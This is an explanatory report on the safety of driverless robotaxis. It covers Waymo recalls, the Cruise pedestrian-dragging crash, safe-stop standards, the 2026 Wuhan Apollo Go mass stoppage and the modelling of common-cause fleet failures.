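Waymo's recalls began well before the floods. In May 2025, NHTSA (2025) recorded a recall of 1,212 vehicles whose software could let them hit chains and gates. Parks counted six recalls by the time of the construction-zone recall, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The table lists the recalls described here.

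| Recall | Situation | Waymo vehicles covered | Reported events | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | Collisions without injuries | Software |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software |
| May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | 1 car in floodwater | Weather and map limits |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | Freeway suspension |
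| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | Freeway suspension |
| November 2026 | Hand signals at junctions | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software |

In each freeway recall, the number of incidents was less than 0.5% of the number of vehicles covered. As in the San Antonio flood, every car had the defect but few met the conditions that triggered it, so the harm stayed local. A storm can affect more cars at once than a set of cones because it can flood streets across a city, which is why at least five cars were stranded in San Francisco in one morning. Each car blocked only the street it was on, but the rest of the fleet ran the same software and was vulnerable to the same weather.

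### Shrinking the domain

Operators respond to these defects by shrinking the operational design domain because it is their quickest repair. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood, but the first freeway software update came four weeks after the May suspension. A restriction also works before anyone has found the cause, since driverless cars that are kept off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with their software.

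Waymo presents its domain in Northern California as a map, from which it can easily remove freeways. To remove flooded streets, it has to know where the water is, so it depends on a flood forecast. In Atlanta, the warning came too late. Waymo can compensate by excluding a very large area, as it did when it closed the whole Bay Area service on 23 November, but passengers then lose the service even on streets that stay dry.

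California's new rules also let local emergency officials shrink the domain. They can send manufacturers a temporary electronic "do not enter" zone, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cars inside the zone must leave, and no others may enter. This would suit a burst water main better than a weather rule would, but officials would first have to learn of the flood, and a car already stuck in the water could not leave.

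Keeping cars away from a hazard also prevents engineers from gaining experience with it. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect data without relying on the driverless system to handle every closure. Floods are harder to test in because they are brief and a mistake can destroy the car.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo has responded to critics by saying these failures are rare. During the May suspension, it told Fox Business that its vehicles navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). At 10,000 a day, they would have navigated construction zones 380,000 times in the 38 days when the 13 incidents occurred, or about 29,000 times per incident.

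That is a low rate, but all 13 incidents were on freeways, and the daily figure does not separate freeways from city streets. The incidents were also clustered, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If cars with the same software pass the same confusing closure, the first mistake makes further mistakes more likely. An average over thousands of ordinary roadworks is a poor measure of that risk.

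Waymo's general safety record supports its case more strongly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. But the DMV's order addresses the danger to people working in closed lanes, who rely on drivers to respect the closure. A fleet can have far fewer crashes overall and still be unusually dangerous to these workers, because collisions with them may be too rare to affect the overall rate.

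Waymo described its November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. That description is partly fair, since aviation and other industries also find defects in service and repair them. But with this approach, some situations will first be discovered on public roads.

### Why the list may never be complete

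A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles and still regularly encounter kinds of situations that are new to it. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situations, and a fleet encounters each on average once in 100 million miles. After 200 million miles, the chance that it has never encountered a particular kind is e⁻², or about 13.5%, so about 135 kinds would still be new to it. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would then encounter a new kind almost three times a week, though most would probably be harmless.

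Combinations of features add more situations to the list. The school bus failure came from two features that each made sense, and 50 such features form 1,225 pairs. Engineers can rule out many pairs and test others in simulation, but a software update can change how a pair interacts after testing. Expanding into new places also adds situations. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions.

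One possible solution is to add a component with broad knowledge instead of another specialist detector, as Waymo has tried to do with its vision-language model. A model trained on a wide range of text and images has probably encountered floods, smoke and police officers in many forms, so engineers may not need to anticipate each one. But a car that recognises a flood must still determine whether it can cross, and in San Antonio the car had already detected the water.

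## Stopping as the safe response

If the Waymo car in San Antonio had stopped short of the floodwater, it would have been standing in a lane of a 40 mph road, which is usually better than driving into the water. The safe-stop premise is that a vehicle in trouble can nearly always reach a state in which it does little harm. Its ability to do so depends on where it stops, how it gets there, and whether its software has correctly identified what just happened.

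### Why a car can stop and an aircraft cannot

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a harmless state, as when a junction's signals change to flashing red. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually by switching to backup components. An airliner over the ocean may be hours from a runway, the only place where it can safely stop, so its essential controls have to be fail-operational. A car travelling at 40 km/h, by contrast, can stop in less than two seconds.

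Cars therefore need less redundancy than aircraft, but they still need some. Slowing gently from 70 mph to a halt on a motorway shoulder takes about 15 seconds and 250 metres, and the car has to steer, brake and check the next lane throughout. If there is no shoulder and the next exit is 2 kilometres away, it has to drive for another minute despite the fault. Robotaxis have backup steering, brakes and power to keep the car under control until it stops.

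Stopping is also fail-safe only if the stopped car does little harm. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) calls the intended end state a *minimal risk condition*, defined as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi's, must be able to reach this condition without a human driver.

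J3016 allows a car to stop in its current path, leave the active lanes, or drive back to its depot, depending on what has failed and where. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might continue to the hard shoulder, while a slow shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately.

The definition of a minimal risk condition does not require the risk to be minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman pointed out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). A rough scale of harm for four stopping places shows how much the risk can vary.

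| Place | Stopped in lane | Stopped at the edge or on the shoulder | Parked out of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | Low: drivers steer around it | Very low | Very low |
| Motorway | High: traffic approaches at 70 mph | Moderate: traffic passes close by | Very low, after a longer drive with the fault |
| Level crossing | Extreme if any part of the car is in a train's path | Just as extreme if the edge is also in the train's path | Very low |
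| Fire station exit | Low until a call comes in, then high | The same if the car still blocks the exit | Very low |

When a car stops on a motorway, the danger grows with each driver who approaches. If 1,000 cars an hour use the lane and the car is there for 20 minutes, about 330 drivers have to notice it in time. If one driver in 10,000 fails to, the chance of a collision is about 3%. On a quiet street with 30 cars an hour, the same assumptions give 0.1%, and any collision would be at a lower speed.

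At the fire station, the harm depends on whether a call comes in while the car is blocking the exit. If the station answers ten calls a day, the chance of that during a 20-minute blockage is about 13%. On a level crossing, even a few seconds can be too long, since a loaded freight train may need more than a kilometre to stop. A car that develops a fault there but can still move should keep going until it is clear of the track. A car should also wait before the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

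The car can't apply any of this unless it knows where it is. A fault in localization could make it treat a level crossing as an ordinary stretch of road, so choosing a safe place to stop can depend on the component that has failed.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco severely injured a pedestrian by trying to reach a minimal risk condition. The car belonged to Cruise, then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, and had no passengers.

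Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their findings into one timeline. The reports are not independent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

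The Cruise car and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman began crossing on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocks her way | 13.5 mph |
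| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | The impact has carried her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software commands steering and braking | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
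| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. The second collision would not have happened without the first, but Exponent found that the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide with each other.

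The Cruise car's tracking of the woman became intermittent two seconds before it hit her. The car braked because it detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible person. Braking for an unidentified object was sensible, and a similar rule would probably have helped Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, but the car was cautious only until it stopped.

At impact, the car's bodywork hid much of the woman from its lidar. The collision detector then reported a side impact instead of a person under the car. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors that led the car to continue when it should have made an emergency stop. The car had incorrectly determined where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

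The car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it dragged the woman about 20 feet. Its left side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

Her body resisted the car's movement and made the left front wheel spin. The software registered the wheel slip as a loss of control over the car's motion and slowed the car to a halt, which did not require detecting a person. This limited her injuries, because the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

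Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. As in Leveson's account of system accidents, the parts could all work as designed and still cause harm together. Pulling over may have been a reasonable response to a minor side impact, but the software had misclassified the collision. Error containment and safe stopping are therefore less separate than listing them as two premises suggests, because the decision to stop may rely on the same perception that failed to contain the error.

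The woman survived. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, according to Cruise's statement. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as reported in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

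In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business and combine Cruise's technical staff with its own to work on assisted and automated driving for personal cars.

### When to stay put

Koopman's main lesson from the pull-over is that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be under the car. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see from slightly delayed video that the car had hit a pedestrian, but it was already pulling over.

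Waiting delays other drivers, and Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic influenced Cruise's design. But a short wait causes little delay. If a car blocks a lane for 30 seconds while 800 cars an hour arrive behind it, and the queue then clears at 1,800 cars an hour, the drivers in the queue lose about three minutes in total. A thousand such waits would add up to about 50 hours. If just one of them kept a car from dragging someone, most people would probably consider the delay justified.

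The reasons for stopping at once apply beyond collisions. When a car's sensors or position estimate are in doubt, stopping is often safer because the car then depends on other drivers to see it, rather than on its own perception to avoid hitting people. Stopping also removes the car's kinetic energy and gives a person time to look at the scene.

A car can accept more risk in pulling over on a motorway than on a quiet street. Given the collision risks calculated above, moving from a motorway lane to the shoulder is worthwhile if the manoeuvre has less than a 3% chance of causing an equally bad crash. On the quiet street, the chance must be below 0.1%. A car with one doubtful sensor might therefore try to reach the shoulder on the motorway but stay where it is on the street. After hitting someone, it should stay where it is on either road unless it can rule out that the person is trapped.

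As with the threshold for stopping at floodwater, these figures leave out the extra harm when many cars stop at once.

### A floor for minimal risk

Smith wants to raise the standard for an acceptable stop. In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), he proposed splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* condition is the best stop the car can make, given any limits or faults in its driving system. The *expected* condition is the stop a working driving system should achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

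He illustrates the difference with three cars that all stop in a live lane:

- A driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, so the car cannot reach the shoulder.
- A blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable for everyone.
- A deer destroys critical sensors, so the system cannot tell whether the path to the shoulder is clear.

In the first two cases, no driving system could do better, so the stop meets both conditions. In the third, the vehicle can still move and the shoulder is still available. Stopping in the lane may be the best this system can do, but Smith would count it as a system failure because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

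From this he derives a minimum standard. A car that cannot continue should stop outside active travel lanes, unless the road environment or some part of the vehicle other than its driving system prevents it. A cheap design would no longer lower what is expected of the car. A system that had no backup power and halted in its lane when the main supply failed would not meet the standard, even if it halted reliably.

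The floor also keeps Level 4 distinct from Level 3. A Level 3 system drives by itself but relies on a person to take over when it asks, while a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition alone. If any stop the system achieved counted as that condition, every system that can stop would reach it. The usual example of Level 3, a car that stops in its lane if the driver ignores a request to take over, would then qualify as Level 4.

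Smith applied the argument to Waymo after its cars stopped in junctions and live lanes during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* repeats his earlier view that a system would arguably be Level 3 if it simply paused in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not. That label would fit a robotaxi poorly because nobody inside is ready to drive.

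Smith concedes that it is difficult to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. If a brake actuator fails, the answer could depend on whether an ordinary car would have the same actuator, but a car built without a steering wheel may have no ordinary version for comparison. J3016 already draws such a line for other purposes, but more would depend on it under Smith's floor.

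The Cruise crash suggests another objection, which is that a company that loses its Level 4 label when its cars stop in lanes has a reason to make them pull over more readily. Smith's definitions did not require the Cruise car to pull over, because the person trapped under it was part of the driving environment and prevented a safe move to the kerb. The expected condition was for the car to remain where it had stopped. In the deer example, Smith would also accept that stopping in the lane was right at that moment, but he would still record it as a failure.

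That distinction would help regulators, who could count stops in live lanes without treating each one as a bad decision. A company with many such stops might need better backup sensors, even if every car responded as well as it could after the fault. Keeping engineers from optimizing for the count would be harder.

Smith also wanted a ranking of stops, from halting in place, through a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a car park, to the entrance of a hospital emergency department. Passengers can be at risk as well as other road users. If a passenger is having a heart attack, an empty street may be the wrong place to stop, even if the car is perfectly parked.

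### What China and the United Nations require

China's draft mandatory standard requires the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy using its onboard equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The system may not leave the problem to remote staff. The drafters completed the version for final approval on 16 June 2026, according to FintecDaily.

FintecDaily presents the requirement as a test Baidu must pass after the Wuhan stoppage, which it attributes to a lost cloud connection. But a car that stops in its lane when it loses its connection is also acting on its own. The standard would prevent a similar stoppage only if regulators judged it unreasonable for a car to stop in its lane when it could have driven somewhere safer. In July, the standard was still an approval draft, so it did not yet bind manufacturers.

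The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two belong to separate treaties and take effect in different ways.

Regulation No. 185 concerns the approval of vehicles, and countries under its treaty can recognise one another's approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives those countries six months to object. The regulation will enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

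The global technical regulation is not law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty considers whether to put all or part of the text into national law, and can decline if it gives notice of the reason. The United States belongs to the treaty, so the rules will bind American robotaxis only if American regulators adopt them.

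The UN fallback requirement does not set Smith's floor, in either name or substance. The text uses "mitigated risk condition" in place of "minimal risk condition". Smith regrets the change, but the new term at least avoids claiming that the remaining risk is minimal. According to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under the proposed guidance, the car should come to a complete stop with the parking brake on, for example in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

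Another proposal for the guidance is closer to Smith's position. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that after a car leaves its operational design domain, its driving system must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a human user is available to take over. Under the "aim to" wording, a car with a broken driveshaft could comply without reaching such a place, but so could a system that tries to reach the shoulder and regularly fails.

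The flexibility makes sense because a regulation that required every car to leave its lane would be wrong for the car with the broken driveshaft and dangerous for someone under the wheels. The draft technical regulation is also general elsewhere. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it requires that the system's driving not cause a collision and that the system try to reduce the severity of unavoidable ones, but it sets no objective, quantitative performance limits. Manufacturers and approval authorities will therefore have to use safety cases, tests and experience on the road to work out what counts as a good enough stop.

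That experience may be incomplete. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April submission on the reporting of failed fallbacks, points out that the text does not define an unsafe place or require a report when a car reaches the mitigated risk condition in one. A collision might still have to be reported under another heading. But if a car stopped on a level crossing and someone moved it before a train came, the manufacturer could count the fallback as a success.

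## Why many vehicles can fail at once

Engineers design safe stops for individual cars. If a hundred cars stop in their lanes during the same hour, each may have responded correctly to its own fault, but the city still has a hundred blocked lanes. Under the independence premise, cars fail separately, so this seldom happens. The premise is wrong when cars share a common cause of failure, which is one event or defect that makes many of them fail together.

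Cars fail together when they share a defect and the trigger reaches many of them at about the same time. A shared defect alone, like the one behind Waymo's flood recall, is not enough.

### What a fleet shares

| Shared by the cars | What could stop many at once | Cars affected |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | A defect that a date or a lost connection activates | Every car on that version |
| Map | A wrong or corrupted update | Every car that uses the affected area |
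| Cloud service | A crashed server or an expired security certificate | Every car connected to it |
| Mobile network | An outage or overload | Every car that relies on that network |
| Power supply | A blackout that turns off signals and mobile masts | Cars in the blacked-out districts |
| Weather | Flooding, snow or dense smoke | Cars under the same storm or smoke |

In August 2024, well before the 2026 stoppage, Baidu suspended its Wuhan service because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily. Weather can also close a whole service. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, describes a customer whose app displayed a promise to find a car within a minute. None came, and customer service later said the weather had stopped the service across the city.

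Baidu's terms of use, updated on 18 August 2026, list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. Any of these could affect many cars at once.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to include common causes in a reliability calculation is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for safety systems in nuclear reactors. If each unit fails at a total rate λ, the model splits that rate into two parts:

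λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Units fail individually at the rate (1 − β)λ and all together at the rate βλ, so β is the fraction of a unit's failures that also affect every other unit.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars in continuous operation, and each stops unexpectedly once in 10,000 hours.

| β | A car stops by itself about every | The whole fleet stops about every | Average stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|
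| 0 | 10 hours | Never | 877 |
| 1% | 10.1 hours | 114 years | 877 |
| 10% | 11.1 hours | 11.4 years | 877 |

The average number of stops is the same in every row, but the worst hour is very different. If the cars are independent, the worst hour of a typical year has about three stops, and the chance of 100 or more in any one hour is below 10⁻²⁵⁰. With β at 10%, an hour with 1,000 stops happens about once every 11 years.

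An operator could easily miss this difference in its own records. A fleet with β at 1% has a 92% chance of going ten years without a fleet-wide stop, and a fleet with β at 10% still has a 42% chance. Ten years without such a stop is therefore weak evidence that the cars fail independently.

Making each car more reliable doesn't solve the problem either. If engineers cut single-car stops to a tenth but leave the common causes alone, a fleet that started with β at 10% will have about 170 stops a year instead of 877. The whole fleet will still stop at once every 11 years, and β will rise to about 53% because common causes will account for a larger share of the remaining stops.

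The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit. More refined versions give each unit some chance of surviving, as many of Baidu's cars in Wuhan apparently did.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Wuhan's police emergency line began receiving reports of immobile robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service at about 8:57 p.m., according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). Videos showed the cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the cars had stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car, helping passengers out and towing the vehicles. The last stranded passengers were out by the early hours of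 1 April, according to the technology site TechNode.

The emergency buttons worked for some passengers but not for others. One man's car turned a corner and stopped, and the screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds and got out by himself, according to an account quoted by FintecDaily.

A passenger surnamed Lu was in a car that stopped on the elevated Third Ring Road with large trucks speeding past on both sides, and a video he provided showed the car's phone system repeatedly disconnecting his calls, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. About half an hour after the stop, an automated voice in the car cited a "network issue", Wang Zhen (2026) reported in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at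 scale*. The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Lu stayed inside until after 11 p.m., when police and an Apollo Go driver reached him, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Another passenger told reporters that a passing traffic officer had helped her off an elevated road and that she still had to pay her fare.

Nobody has published when each car stopped. City News Service reported that Lu said at about 10:40 p.m. that he had been in the car for nearly two hours, which would mean it stopped at about 8:45. HK01 reported that he reached two hours shortly after 10, so his car would have stopped well before the first calls to police. If HK01's timing is right, the cars may have stopped over most of an hour rather than all at once. But both times rest on a frightened passenger's estimate, which is weak evidence.

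Sources also disagree about how many cars stopped. TechNode wrote of dozens, while a July commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng said 80 to 100. Reuters reported at least 100, citing a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. An Associated Press story carried by Courthouse News attributed "more than 100" to a police statement, but the police notice as HK01 reproduced it mentions only "multiple" vehicles. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) cites social media reports of "hundreds", the highest figure. About a hundred is the best-supported figure, and it seems to rest largely on one officer's statement.

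Police said nobody was injured and did not mention collisions in their notice. TechNode and ifeng both reported several rear-end collisions, which could have happened without injuries. ChinaEVHome described one in which the driver of a Tank 300, a large off-road vehicle, could not avoid hitting a stopped robotaxi on the Dongfeng Avenue elevated road. The crash badly damaged the front of the Tank, and the authorities ruled that both sides were liable.

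The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. The Hong Kong site Sing Tao Headline reported that Baidu had about 400 cars in Wuhan, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reported more than 1,000. A hundred stopped cars would be about a quarter of the smaller fleet or a tenth of the larger one. Some of the other cars may have been parked or charging, so the share of cars on the road that stopped could have been much higher.

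### What may have stopped them

The usual explanation in the press is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud. ifeng stated as fact that the lost link triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which made the cars stop where they were, but named no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang Zhen that a communications breakdown between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. TechNode's analysts left both possibilities open.

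The passengers' accounts fit a lost connection fairly well. Customer service and the automated message both gave a network problem as the cause. Lu's car later drove itself to the roadside, so its steering, brakes and motor still worked, and its sensors probably did too. Passengers could call the police, so a citywide mobile outage is unlikely. Press reports placed the stopped cars only in Wuhan, although Apollo Go ran in more than a dozen cities, so the cause may have been a server or a setting specific to Wuhan.

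None of this rules out a software defect. A faulty self-check could also halt a car until someone cleared it remotely, and customer service might call that a network problem. Both explanations could be true, since a brief network fault could trigger a defect in how the software handles lost connections.

On 2 April, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish the findings of their investigation, according to FintecDaily. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had publicly disclosed details of the cause by late July, and FintecDaily found the same in September. Baidu published its third-quarter results on 16 November. 杨's summary, *百度Q3财报* (2026), covers the robotaxi business in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong and repeats the company's claim of an excellent safety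 record, but does not mention Wuhan.

The secrecy limits what other operators can learn. If the cause was an expired server certificate, they could check their own certificates in an afternoon. If the cars misread a weak signal as a lost one, they would need different tests. Without a published cause, they learn only that a large fleet can stop together, which the beta-factor model already implies.

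### The freeze and the return

The official response extended well beyond the cars that stopped. In April, officials from three government agencies met representatives of the cities with robotaxis, ordered local safety reviews and stopped issuing new licences, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The suspension prevented companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities. The report came from Bloomberg, and Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the report.

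The freeze also applied to Baidu's rivals, although Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. Baidu paused service in several other cities too. By late June, 王 found that service had resumed in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing or Hefei.

Regulators completed the industry-wide review in late June and began issuing permits again, city by city, according to people quoted in The Straits Times. From early July, Wuhan residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars on the streets, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, customers could order rides in three districts, Hanyang, Caidian and the economic development zone, according to ifeng. FintecDaily reported that users in the development zone completed trips, while orders in Caidian went unanswered for long periods. The service avoided the crowded city centre.

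Baidu had run driverless rides in Wuhan for about three and a half years before the stoppage. One stoppage in that time is statistically compatible with a long-run average anywhere from once every eight months to once in about 140 years. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) counted Wuhan as the second mass robotaxi failure in a little under four months, after San Francisco's in December 2025, and blamed centralized cloud systems for making fleets vulnerable. Two events are still few, but they make the longest intervals look unlikely for the industry as a whole. If 20 cities each had the fleet in the table with β at 10%, one of them would have a fleet-wide stop about every seven months.

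### Staged releases and smaller groups

Operators can reduce the risk from bad software by releasing it in stages. They install a new version on a few cars, watch for trouble, and then install it on the rest. Suppose 50 cars drive 20 hours a day for a week with the new version, or 7,000 car-hours. A defect that stops a car once in 1,000 hours would almost certainly appear, but one that stops a car once in 100,000 hours would have only about a 7% chance of appearing.

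Staging is weakest against the defects most likely to stop a whole fleet. Suppose a new version handles a lost cloud connection badly. If the connection holds throughout the trial week, the 50 cars will run normally and the defect will reach all 1,000. Engineers can find such a defect by triggering it themselves, for example by cutting the connection to ten test cars. They can test the effects of an expired certificate or a corrupted map in the same way, but they can only test triggers they have thought of.

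Staged release also has a drawback when the new version is a repair. Waymo restricted every affected car on the day of the San Antonio flood, and a week-long trial would have left most of the fleet exposed to the next storm. A sensible rule might be to stage new features but send restrictions to every car at once, since a faulty restriction usually takes cars out of service. But a faulty restriction that makes cars halt on the road could cause the kind of stoppage it was meant to prevent.

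Operators can also release server software in stages and divide the cars between separate groups of servers. With β at 10%, the 1,000 cars could be split into ten groups of 100, each with its own servers. If each server group fails as often as the single system did, one of the groups will stop about every 14 months, but each failure will stop only 100 cars. The average number of car stops per year is unchanged.

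Splitting the fleet into groups still helps, because recovery crews can clear only so many cars an hour. At 20 an hour, clearing 1,000 cars takes 50 hours, and the cars block the road for a total of about 25,000 car-hours. Clearing 100 cars takes five hours and adds up to about 250 car-hours, so ten small stoppages at different times cause about a tenth as much blockage as one large one. The benefit disappears if all ten groups receive the same bad update on the same night, or if they all depend on one login service that nobody had listed as a dependency.

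### Driving without a network

A robotaxi can brake, steer and follow a lane without a cloud connection. An operator may still want a disconnected car to stop, because remote staff can't monitor it, respond to its requests for help or direct it off the road.

How cars stop greatly affects how much a network failure disrupts traffic. Zhu told Wang Zhen that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. A car could ignore a network outage of a few seconds, finish its trip or drive to a suitable parking place after a longer one, and halt in its lane only if something else was wrong. China's draft standard moves toward this approach by requiring the onboard system to cope when communication fails. Cars would still lose the network simultaneously, but they would no longer all block the road at once.

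Some cars would still get stuck. Suppose each car needs remote help about once an hour, and 100 disconnected cars each drive for ten minutes to reach a parking place. About 15 of them would meet a situation they couldn't resolve and stop in the road. That is far better than 100, but the 15 would be in the places where cars most need help, such as roadworks or a junction where a police officer is directing traffic.

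Letting cars continue to drive after losing contact also weakens human control. If a fleet stops responding because someone has broken into its servers or an update has failed, the operator may want every car off the road as quickly as possible. Cars designed to keep driving without contact will take longer to stop. Engineers can limit this delay by having each car store an expiry time, so that it can drive for only ten or fifteen minutes without contact.

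### Different designs side by side

An operator could also run two unrelated driving systems, each in half the fleet, so that a software defect in one would stop at most 500 of the 1,000 cars. Or the operator could put both systems in every car, so that one catches the other's mistakes. Using both in every car would be far more valuable if the systems failed independently, and engineers long hoped that programs written by separate teams would.

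John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

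Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a likely reason a year earlier. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for nearly everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

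E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, two detectors would both fail with probability (E[θ])², the square of the average failure rate. The true probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one road scene in 1,000 is hard, and each detector fails on a random half of the hard scenes and none of the others. Each detector then fails on one scene in 2,000. If failures were independent, two detectors would both fail on one scene in 4 million, but they will both fail on one in 4,000, even if separate teams built them.

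The experiment drew strong criticism, notably from Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the use of multiple program versions and later led work on the 2004 taxonomy. He and his colleagues argued that a more rigorous development process would have prevented many of the shared mistakes. Student programs are also an imperfect guide to industrial ones. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that using several versions was useless.

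Their data support that reply. A single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. A majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. Diversity reduced failures nineteenfold, a large improvement, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a reduction of more than six hundredfold.

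Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two teams use different methods, the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and joint failures can then be even rarer than independence predicts. For example, low sun can blind a camera but hardly affects lidar. However, neither sensor can measure the depth of muddy floodwater. Two neural networks trained on the same recorded driving would probably also both be weak in conditions that the recordings rarely include, such as snow.

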